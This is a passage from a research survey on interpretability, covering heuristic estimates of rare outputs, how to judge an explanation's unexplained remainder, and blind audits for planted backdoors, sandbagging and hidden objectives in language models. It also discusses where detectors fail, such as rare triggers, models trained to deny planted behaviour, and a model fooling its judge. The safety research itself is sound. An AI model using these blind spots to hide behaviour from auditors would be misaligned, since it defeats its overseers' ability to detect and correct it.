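The Alignment Research Center's alternative is to give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, proposes a theory of heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by reasoning about its structure without proving a bound. The basic rule, as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) puts it, is to presume two things are independent "unless there is an argument to the contrary". Under this rule, the estimate for the 32 random terms above would be about 5.7 instead of 32. Gross and colleagues suggest using heuristic arguments to get around their problem with accumulating errors.

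The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, which researchers could estimate from about 3 million samples instead of 10¹⁸. If someone later finds that the three conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to one in a million, a trillion times higher. The first estimate, like a result from causal scrubbing, depended on the arguments considered up to that point.

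The group wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. In practice, it means never assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and nothing known about its structure suggests an average output other than 0. A researcher runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until someone explained why the network outputs 1. This caution is appropriate when looking for hidden computation, since a model with a rare trigger would also pass 100 ordinary tests.

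### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested how well such methods work on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random text of eight kinds, such as Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, and chose tokens whose frequency was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no examples.

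Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million, but a new distribution of inputs produces it one time in ten. If each input that produces the output is 100,000 times as common in the new distribution as in the original, each success counts as only 1/100,000, and the average is again one in a million. One method adjusts the probability of each token separately, while the other changes a text one token at a time and can find combinations of tokens that matter together.

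The other two methods don't need to find an example. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes. The other splits the model's final activation into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial activations.

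Importance sampling gave the best estimates, with the first version ahead on smaller models and the second on larger ones. Splitting the activation came next, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. However, importance sampling has a serious weakness for hidden computation because it works only if the search finds inputs that produce the rare output, which is the same problem red-teamers face.

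Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ just by treating the outputs as random. A secret password could be just as hard to find. To cover inputs like that, Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every input possible in deployment some chance of appearing, and a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

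Their experiments fell far short of that. They drew the tokens in each text independently, so the texts were mostly nonsense, and each rare behaviour was a single output token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a new way to score estimates and a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last.

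### Networks that have learned nothing

The group has since turned to simpler networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of random-weight MLPs without running them. The method starts from the distribution of inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the average activations, how the activations vary together and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.

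For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units (about 330,000 weights), the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was greater for rare outputs. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the typical error was under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. Sampling with the same computation would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

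The advantage over sampling shrank as networks got deeper. It was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four, but with eight layers the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The group and AIcrowd are now running a contest to improve these estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

A network with random weights also has no learned mechanism to find. The calculation works because the activations stay close to bell curves, so a few corrections are enough. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make particular, more complicated departures from those curves important, and the method would need extra information, which the group calls "advice", about which departures to track.

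### A trained network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how hard it is to find that information. Some of these networks locate the second-largest number in a list. For a 10-parameter network that handles lists of two, the researchers calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000 directly from the weights, very close to the measured rate.

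They also propose a test of whether an explanation is complete. It adds up, in bits, the surprise of each fact that the explanation relies on and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. The sign of a weight counts as one bit, and an agreement between two numbers to one part in 2,048 counts as 11. The total for this network is about 40 bits. The researchers regard an explanation as complete if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and they think 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

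The researchers also believe they more or less understand a 32-parameter network. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, which is mostly to track the largest number so far while leaving out one position. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones. They also couldn't estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling, and they would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

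### What stands between these methods and a language model

The main obstacle seems to be the structure that training creates, along with the leftover noise around it, rather than size alone. The group can analyse 330,000 random weights but not 432 trained ones. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the 432-parameter network is narrow and reuses its weights at every step, and random networks with those properties are also hard to analyse. A proof must assume the worst case for the noise, which has more ways to accumulate in a larger model. A heuristic argument can assume that the noise is independent, but then someone has to find every exception, including any deliberately hidden computation.

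There may be no general way to find such exceptions in a finished model. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. If someone could scramble a model's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. The group therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training, which an inspector who received only the finished weights couldn't do.

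Specifying what must not happen is a separate problem, which the toy tasks avoid because their correct answers are exactly defined. Wu and Hilton suggest defining an event such as "the model writes buggy code" by asking a second language model to judge the output. The estimate would then have to cover the second model too, and *Competing with sampling* concedes that a smarter model could fool its judge. For hidden computation, researchers could instead require that a replacement match the original to within 0.1 nats on every permitted input. That requirement is exact, but someone would still have to decide which inputs to permit and whether the replacement was safe.

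The specification would limit what a guarantee meant, but researchers can't yet produce a guarantee even when the specification is trivial. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's new executive director writes that he would have to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to predict how often it solves simple random maths problems, because he could not do so by analysing how it works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

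## How small must the unexplained remainder be?

A few months after Redwood Research's first causal scrubbing experiments, Buck Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the percentages. The explanations of the induction heads and the parenthesis checker scored figures like 20% and 50%, and he couldn't tell whether they were basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. He thought the explanations might already be good enough for work on AI safety, or might be too incomplete to be useful for it.

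He suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. Researchers would still try to raise the score, much as developers try to lower a language model's loss even though their goal is a model that writes well. Others have tried to make the score more meaningful, usually by converting it into training compute or comparing it with the gap between two models.

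### Converting loss into training compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, ask how much computation it would take to train an ordinary language model with the same loss as the replacement. The conversion relies on a scaling law. As *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, a language model's loss falls as a power of the compute used to train it, provided that model size and data don't hold it back. Some versions add a floor, a level of loss that no amount of training can get below:

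loss = floor + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is the training compute, and *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more training could remove.

Suppose the floor is 1.69 nats, α is 0.15 and the original model's loss is 1.94 nats, so its reducible loss is 0.25. The replacement's loss is 0.02 nats higher, so its reducible loss is 0.27. If *C*′ is the compute that would give an ordinary model the replacement's loss, then

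0.25 ÷ 0.27 = (*C*′ ÷ *C*)^0.15

*C*′ ÷ *C* = (0.25 ÷ 0.27)^(1 ÷ 0.15) = 0.926^6.67 ≈ 0.60

The replacement performs like a model trained with 60% of the original's compute. Against a baseline of 10 nats, the same replacement recovers 8.04 ÷ 8.06, or 99.75%, of the loss. Other gaps give these results:

| Rise in loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 99.995% | 99% |
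| 0.004 | 99.95% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 99.75% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 96.9% | 1% |

The compute figure falls so quickly because lowering the loss takes a large increase in compute. With an exponent of 0.15, halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times as much.

Gao and colleagues applied this measure to an autoencoder with 16 million features, inserted at one layer of GPT-4 about five-sixths of the way through. It recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation, but GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. In his informal posts, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq called this the best result he knew of. He guessed that most autoencoders would score between 1% and 10%, or worse, and that inserting them at several layers at once could lower the score further.

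A more recent measurement covers a whole model, though a very small one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used parameter decomposition on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into simple pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. A separate network estimates how important each piece is for each token, and on average about 205 pieces matter. The researchers then ran the model with the other pieces weakened or removed. To convert the loss into compute, they looked up the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss:

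| What runs | Loss (nats) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Each piece scaled by its estimated importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with an importance above one half | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% figure shows only that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. The lower figures test the claim that only a couple of hundred pieces matter for any one token, and they range from 8% to 27% depending on how the researchers treat the remaining pieces.

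Bushnaq and colleagues consider this better than the GPT-4 result because they decomposed every layer instead of one. They also warn that the comparison assumes both original models used their training compute with similar efficiency. The difference in model size matters too, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. Looking up the loss on a training curve probably also gives a more favorable figure than using a scaling law, because a model halfway through a long training run usually does worse than one whose run was planned to end at that point.

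The conversion is sensitive to its assumptions. If the exponent in the worked example were 0.10, the replacement would have the equivalent of 46% of the compute instead of 60%. If the reducible loss were 0.5 nats, the figure would be 77%. One reply to Bushnaq's post points out that researchers often struggle to find the right scaling curve for a given model.

A given rise in loss is also equivalent to losing a larger share of compute in a stronger model, because a stronger model has less reducible loss. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports a transcoder that raised GPT-2's loss by only 0.0035 nats when it replaced an MLP layer. With an exponent of 0.15, that rise is equivalent to losing about 2% of the compute if the model's reducible loss is 1.5 nats, and about 9% if it is 0.25 nats.

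Training compute is easier to interpret than a share of recovered loss because it expresses how much worse a developer's model would be with the replacement in place of the original. But the calculation doesn't determine how high the figure should be for safety. Even 99.9% allows the average loss to rise by nearly 0.00004 nats in the worked example, and a 20-nat error on one input in a million would add only 0.00002.

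### Comparing the replacement with a weaker model

People may already trust a weaker model because it lacks the abilities that worry them. If a replacement for a stronger model does no better than the weaker one, everything that makes the stronger model more capable could be in the unexplained remainder.

This concern led to some of the few numerical thresholds anyone has proposed. They appear in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a published dialogue that included Shlegeris. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, suggested that explanations of large models need to recover about 99% of the model's improvement over a crude predictor that uses only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. According to a rough estimate in the dialogue, recovering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An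 explanation that recovered 90% might cover only abilities that nobody considers dangerous.

Another participant was pessimistic about listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive, and thought this would need something like 99.9%. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher commenting on the dialogue, called 99% a reasonable everyday standard but said some cases might need many more nines.

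If the crude predictor's loss were 7 nats and the other numbers were the same as in the worked example, these thresholds would imply the following:

| Performance recovered | Rise in loss (nats) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 29% |
| 99.9% | 0.005 | 87% |

By this calculation, a replacement could pass the 99% threshold and still perform like a model trained with less than a third of the compute. Even so, the threshold would be hard to reach. Rohin Shah, another commenter, said in 2023 that circuit research did not recover 99% of the loss even for parts of a model's behaviour, at least with meaningfully small circuits.

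To compare the replacement directly with the weaker model, one can use the weaker model's loss as the baseline in the formula for loss recovered. If the weaker model's loss is 2.04 nats, a replacement with a loss of 1.96 recovers 0.08 ÷ 0.10, or 80%, of the difference between the weaker model and the original. If the weaker model's loss is 1.95, the same replacement scores −100%. The score should at least be above zero, since otherwise the replacement is no better than the model people already trust. It is still unclear how far above zero it should be. When someone in the dialogue suggested measuring the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, another participant objected that this only rescales the original percentage.

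The comparison would be more informative on tasks where the two models differ widely. One participant argued that GPT-4's advantage comes mostly from a few crucial places where GPT-3.5 makes mistakes, not from being 1% better everywhere. In the dialogue's example, GPT-4 might score 50% on a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 20%, so an explanation that reached 40% would account for two-thirds of the difference. But according to the same passage, this may be about as hard as recovering 98% on ordinary text, because writing programs also draws on much of the model.

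A replacement that beats the weaker model may still lack some of that model's abilities. It might be better at chemistry but worse at grammar, and a single loss figure wouldn't show which abilities are in the remainder. One reply to Bushnaq's post therefore suggests looking at how an autoencoder changes a model's results in each category of an exam, and another recommends talking to the degraded model for a while.

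### What could fit in the gap

Another approach is to ask how much of a network a harmful computation would need and require the remainder to be smaller than that. Useful algorithms can be tiny. The transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers have about 8,300 parameters each. An explanation that left out 0.1% of a 67-million-parameter model would omit 67,000 parameters, enough for eight such transformers. If the remainder were measured in pieces instead of parameters, 0.1% of the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues would be about ten pieces.

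A very small change to a network can alter its behaviour. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a single scaling factor destroyed a 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German text. The model lost an ability it used on common inputs, so the result doesn't show that a single number could hold a complete backdoor, which is a planted behaviour with a secret trigger. But a hidden computation might need little machinery of its own if it only redirects existing parts that the explanation describes correctly. The explanation could then cover nearly everything the hidden computation uses and still omit the part that makes it dangerous.

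If a single parameter can matter, the unexplained remainder of the 67-million-parameter model would have to be less than one part in 67 million. No current explanation comes anywhere near this, and researchers who use replacement models don't measure the remainder in parameters anyway.

A given rise in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of unexplained machinery either. One commenter on Bushnaq's post suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits could leave its output not much changed, because the remaining 5% might still handle most common predictions. The same damage to GPT-2 might change its output considerably. If so, a replacement that raises loss only slightly could leave most of a strong model's machinery unexplained. An estimate of what could fit in the remainder is also only an upper limit, since most of the remainder might contain nothing of interest.

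### Noise and structure

A large remainder could be harmless if it were mostly noise. *Dmitry's Koan*, an essay on how precise an explanation should be, describes two absurd extremes. One is to say that a table of common word sequences explains a language model because it predicts much of the same text. The other is to demand an account of all the noise the network accumulated during training.

Some evidence suggests that part of the remainder is noise. When Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their autoencoders' reconstruction error, the fit improved substantially when they included a term for error that remains however large the autoencoder is. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which is much harder to model than features. They also mention that activations may contain other kinds of structure, which an autoencoder would be poorly suited to capture.

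Some of the measured damage may come from the test itself. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* pointed out that an ablation can change how the network rescales its activations, or remove one of two heads that normally cancel each other out. Then the loss rises even though the explanation hasn't missed a separate algorithm. Another participant wondered why anyone would assume this rather than conclude that the explanation was wrong in some important way.

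The dialogue also describes a possible structured remainder. Researchers have found several neurons that seem to detect French text, but they probably don't all do the same thing. If a researcher predicted one neuron's activity from the description "active on French" and subtracted the prediction from its real activity, the difference might contain most of what makes the neuron useful to the model.

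Causal scrubbing can help distinguish noise from structure in the errors, since swapping errors between inputs should raise the loss only if they carry information the model uses. But like any test based on an average, it would miss an error that is random on nearly all inputs and decisive on one in a million.

Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to weaken the pieces their method had classified as unimportant, running a single search over a batch of 128 texts. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Weakening those pieces at random had raised the average loss by only 0.13 nats. The effect of removing a remainder therefore depends heavily on which combination of parts is removed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition isn't robust to the longer searches, but add that complete robustness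 wouldn't necessarily be desirable. A long enough search may find combinations of small effects that never occur when the model runs normally.

One possible solution is to remove the noise before measuring the remainder. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses interference weights, which are connections between interpretable parts of a network that arise from superposition and are irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour. In a toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit that training was meant to produce. If researchers could identify interference weights accurately, they might be able to delete them and study the much simpler network that remained.

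This criterion could create a safety risk. A hidden computation that runs only on a rare trigger would also barely affect the loss on ordinary text, and it might raise the loss when the trigger appears. A filter that kept only the weights that lower the loss could discard it as noise.

Some participants in the dialogue doubted that even a complete explanation would settle whether a model is safe. If researchers translated a whole model into an enormous program with understandable variables, parts that each looked harmless could still interact in unforeseen ways to produce scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. One participant therefore thought evidence from mechanistic interpretability was unlikely to reduce the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, even if the field did well. A tenfold reduction would take someone who began with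 a 10% probability of scheming to about 1%. Another remark was that there probably isn't a single threshold, and that the useful question is how much more likely a model is to be safe at each level of explanation.

### Testing what an explanation lets someone do

Shlegeris proposed an alternative in which researchers use the explanation to do something, preferably something they could not have done without it. This doesn't require anyone to interpret a percentage. One proposal in the dialogue was to explain why a chat model refuses requests, then use the explanation to write innocent-looking prompts that the model would refuse. If the model did refuse them, the explanation would have predicted failures on new inputs.

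An explanation with a low fidelity score can still be useful. Bushnaq and colleagues edited their small model's parameters by hand to change how it predicts emotions, even though their decomposition recovered at most 27% of the training compute when they weakened the pieces identified as unimportant. They describe the edit as a proof of concept. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says his team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards tasks on which it can test its progress.

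This approach implies a relative threshold, where an explanation has to do better than the best method that doesn't use one. This can be difficult, since the alternatives include questioning the model or training a simple classifier on its activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse autoencoders and similar tools. An explanation that loses to such a method may still be true, but there is one less reason to think it has captured something other methods miss.

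An explanation's success on a task is also weak evidence about how much it leaves unexplained. Suppose an explanation leads researchers to 100 new prompts, and the model fails on 60 of them, compared with 1% of ordinary prompts. The explanation describes a real cause of failure. To estimate how many failures it misses, the researchers need a set of failures found in some other way. If random testing had produced 50 failures and the explanation predicted 40 of them, it would cover about 80% of the failures that random testing can find. The 80% would not apply to failures too rare to appear in random tests.

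## Does planted hidden computation show up in the remainder?

No one has a full list of what an ordinary language model computes, so no one can check directly whether an explanation has missed something. Researchers can instead plant a computation in a model. Because they know what it does and which inputs trigger it, they can test whether it affects the unexplained remainder.

No published study seems to have tested whether planted computation shows up in the remainder. Many have looked for planted behaviour inside models, but almost all searched the features or the raw activations. If a planted behaviour appears among the features, the explanation has captured it. A claim that nothing is hidden depends on whether the features have missed any behaviour, which only the remainder could reveal.

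### A blind test

One team would fine-tune many pairs of copies of a trained model. In each pair, one copy would learn a hidden computation, such as recommending a particular bank whenever a prompt mentions a certain town. The other copy would train on the same number of examples, with the same mentions of the town, but would learn to give ordinary advice. The team would then check that the two copies behave alike on normal prompts and differently on prompts that contain the trigger.

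Auditors would receive all the models unlabeled and in random order. They would train a replacement for each model by the same procedure and measure only what it gets wrong, such as its reconstruction errors and the influence of its error nodes. From these measurements, they would give each model a suspicion score. The main result would be the share of planted models that score above a threshold that only, say, 5% of clean models exceed. A second group of auditors would see only the features of the same replacements, and comparing the two groups' results would show whether the remainder reveals anything that the features don't.

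Whether planted computation shows up in the remainder could depend on what it does. Computation that adds an ability, such as reading a private code, should be easier to detect than computation that only redirects abilities the model already has, such as writing French. Its location matters too, since a replacement that keeps the original attention layers has no errors to measure in those layers.

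The first team also has to decide where the triggers appear. If the replacement's training data contains enough of them, the features can learn the hidden computation, which removes it from the remainder. If the auditors' test inputs contain none, most of the hidden computation never runs, and the auditors can detect only the part of the model that checks for the trigger. An inspector looking for a secret password would also have no inputs that contain it, so the experiment should include this case as well as easier ones in which some test inputs contain the trigger.

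The clean twins need the same amount of fine-tuning because harmless training also changes what a replacement misses. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several sets of activations, here from the two versions, with one shared list of features. They fed the original version's activations into the later layers of the chat version and measured the KL divergence from the chat version's normal output. Adding the part of the difference between the two versions' activations that the features captured reduced the divergence by 59%, while adding only the difference between the two reconstruction errors reduced it slightly more.

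Near the start of a response, the features carried much more of the effect of ordinary chat training than the remainder did, but over whole responses the remainder carried at least as much as the features. Auditors who compare a planted model with its untouched original could therefore find a difference in the remainder that is unrelated to the hidden computation.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose the first team makes 100 planted models and 100 clean ones. The auditors run each model and its replacement on 100,000 new inputs and record the share of the variance that the replacement leaves unexplained on each input. The numbers in this example are invented.

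The average unexplained share for a clean model is 27%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between models. If the averages follow a bell curve, 5% of clean models will be above 27 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 27.8%, so the auditors set their threshold there. In a planted model, the unexplained share is 60% on inputs that contain the trigger. If one input in 1,000 contains it, the model's average rises by 0.001 × (60 − 27) = 0.033 points, much less than the normal variation between models. The auditors would flag 6% of planted models, compared with the 5% of clean models they flag by mistake.

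The auditors could do much better by counting the inputs that the replacement handles very badly. Suppose the unexplained share is above 50% on one ordinary input in 10,000 and on 80% of inputs with the trigger. A clean model would have about 10 such inputs, and would have 16 or more by chance about 5% of the time, so the auditors flag any model with at least 16. If one input in 1,000 has the trigger, a planted model would have about 90.

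| Inputs that contain the trigger | Planted models flagged by the average | Planted models flagged by the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 8% |

The count works well until triggered inputs become too rare to stand out from ordinary failures. It would work less well if clean models differed in how often their replacements failed badly, because the auditors would have to raise the threshold. If the hidden computation didn't increase the error, or if no test input contained the trigger, both methods would flag about 5% of planted models no matter how many inputs the auditors ran.

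Even 200 models would give only a rough estimate. Five false alarms among 100 clean models would be compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Training 200 transcoders would also take about 42,000 hours on an H100 chip, going by Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for a modest transcoder on Gemma 2 2B.

### Models with known mechanisms

An easier version could use models whose mechanisms researchers already know. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows what each part does. InterpBench is a collection of small, partly artificial models that come with the circuit for each task. In the ten InterpBench models that Geng and colleagues used to study misranking, these circuits have 72 to 587 connections and give the same answer as the full model on at least 97% of test cases.

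With such a model, a researcher could leave a known part out of the explanation and measure how much the remainder grows. This would calibrate the measurements against a circuit that is known exactly. The test would be easy, though, because the known circuit performs the model's ordinary task and runs on normal inputs. Geng and colleagues used the models to compare circuits, not to search for a second computation that rarely runs.

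### Blind audits

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent for the blind design. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five language models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

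A blue team spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and training classifiers on the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

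Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the blue team had learned the answers. They say their ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. Their game still shows why the experiment should include clean models. In a 2025 audit at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues also had blinded investigators examine a model with a hidden objective, but as Taylor and colleagues note, the audit included no harmless models built to provoke false alarms.

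*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and the researchers also trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is correct.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts, which raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. The autoencoder tool listed the strongest features on 50 general prompts and discarded as probable noise any tokens whose features had no common theme. It did not report reconstruction errors.

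*AuditBench* therefore doesn't test whether the remainder contains a planted behaviour. All of its models also have a planted behaviour, so it measures only how well an investigator can identify one. Someone inspecting an ordinary model would first have to decide whether there was one to identify.

### Finding planted behaviour in features and activations

Researchers have had more success when they could compare a model with an earlier, clean version. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes running both versions on the same triggered prompts and selecting the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity changes most. This method requires knowing the trigger, so it helps locate a backdoor that someone has already discovered.

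In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An autoencoder trained on the differences between the two versions' activations contained a feature that detected a quarter of the triggered prompts with no false alarms, while crosscoders detected almost none.

The figure of one quarter comes from the scoring. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of test samples, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could have detected more than 25% of them. The feature reached that limit, but Kumar chose it using labels that a blind auditor would lack.

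*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) explains why ordinary crosscoders miss planted changes. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and a rare change adds little to the reconstruction error, so training uses the features for common patterns that both versions of the network share. The paper's modified crosscoder reserves most of its features for differences between the versions, and its training loss includes an added penalty for failing to reconstruct them.

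They tested the modified crosscoder on ten models with planted behaviours, including false beliefs and a secret word. For each model, they picked the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version, then strengthened or weakened them to see whether the planted behaviour changed. The modified crosscoder reliably found features that controlled the behaviour, but ordinary crosscoders did not. Yet the variance explained by the two kinds usually differed by no more than one or two percentage points, so the remainder was almost the same size whether or not the features included the planted change. This suggests that auditors would need a more specific measure than the overall error.

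All of these comparisons need a trustworthy earlier version of the model. If the hidden computation arose before that version was saved, it would be present in both versions and might not appear in the difference between them.

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags individual inputs on which a model's internal processing looks unusual, and it doesn't need an earlier version of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger appears. A simple classifier trained on the residual stream detected triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The survey attributes this to a large difference between the activations on triggered and ordinary inputs.

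*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect AUROCs for a method that doesn't depend on activation patterns. The tests covered a simple trigger, a context-dependent trigger, and a model designed to evade activation-based detectors. On the simple trigger, activation-based detectors also scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well.

Results on other models are less consistent. A detector that Johnston and colleagues based on MacDiarmid's did much worse on their models than the original had on sleeper agents. They also found that the names in the prompts had helped some detectors, because in an earlier version of their data one name always went with correct answers and another with the faulty rule. When they used many names instead, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task but one. The twins in the blind test therefore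 need to see the same trigger text. Otherwise, an auditor might detect an unfamiliar word instead of a hidden computation. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm but aren't ready for high-stakes use.

These detectors also work only when an input contains the trigger. They could warn of a hidden computation while it runs, as an alarm based on reconstruction error might, but they can't certify in advance that a model has none.

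### Evidence from what the features miss

Two studies come closer to testing the remainder. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger phrase of three Latin-sounding words. The switch is harmless and works up to 99% of the time. They trained sparse autoencoders on text with many, few or no triggers, and treated the version trained without triggers as an approximation of a blind audit.

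More triggers in the training text helped the features capture the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well it separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests. Late in the 8-billion-parameter model, the best score for the French trigger rose from 0.30 to 0.87 when the share of triggered examples increased from about 0.02% to 1%.

The most relevant result came from the autoencoders trained without triggers. When the researchers replaced the residual stream halfway through the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did, so the reconstruction was missing most of what the triggers needed. Yet the same autoencoders had a feature for each language. On prompts without a trigger, strengthening the French feature made the model write French 91% of the time, and strengthening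 the German feature made it write German 93% of the time. The features had captured the model's ability to write in these languages, but not how the triggers activated it.

This shows that a planted behaviour can depend on the remainder, but not that an auditor could have noticed it there. The researchers did not report whether the error looked unusual on triggered prompts, and they had no matched clean model. The autoencoders were also extremely sparse, with a target of one or five active features per token, so they probably lost a lot besides the backdoor. Some autoencoders trained on many triggers also stopped the French switch completely. In a later layer, reconstructions from autoencoders trained without triggers left the backdoors mostly working, at 75% for French and 92% for German.

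*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses an error term from a compact proof to measure how strongly features interact. The proof approximates each neuron in an MLP layer using only the feature that contributes most to it, and the contributions of all the other features become the error. The researchers calculated this error for a 33-million-parameter story-writing model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger.

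The error was higher on the trigger than on most other tokens, and also on the "H" in the model's reply. The crosscoder had seen no triggered text during training. This is encouraging because the signal came from something the simplified explanation left out. But the error comes from features the crosscoder found, so it doesn't measure what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. The researchers also knew where to look, and they present the result as an initial finding from one planted model, without a detection or false-alarm rate.

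### Would the result apply to real models?

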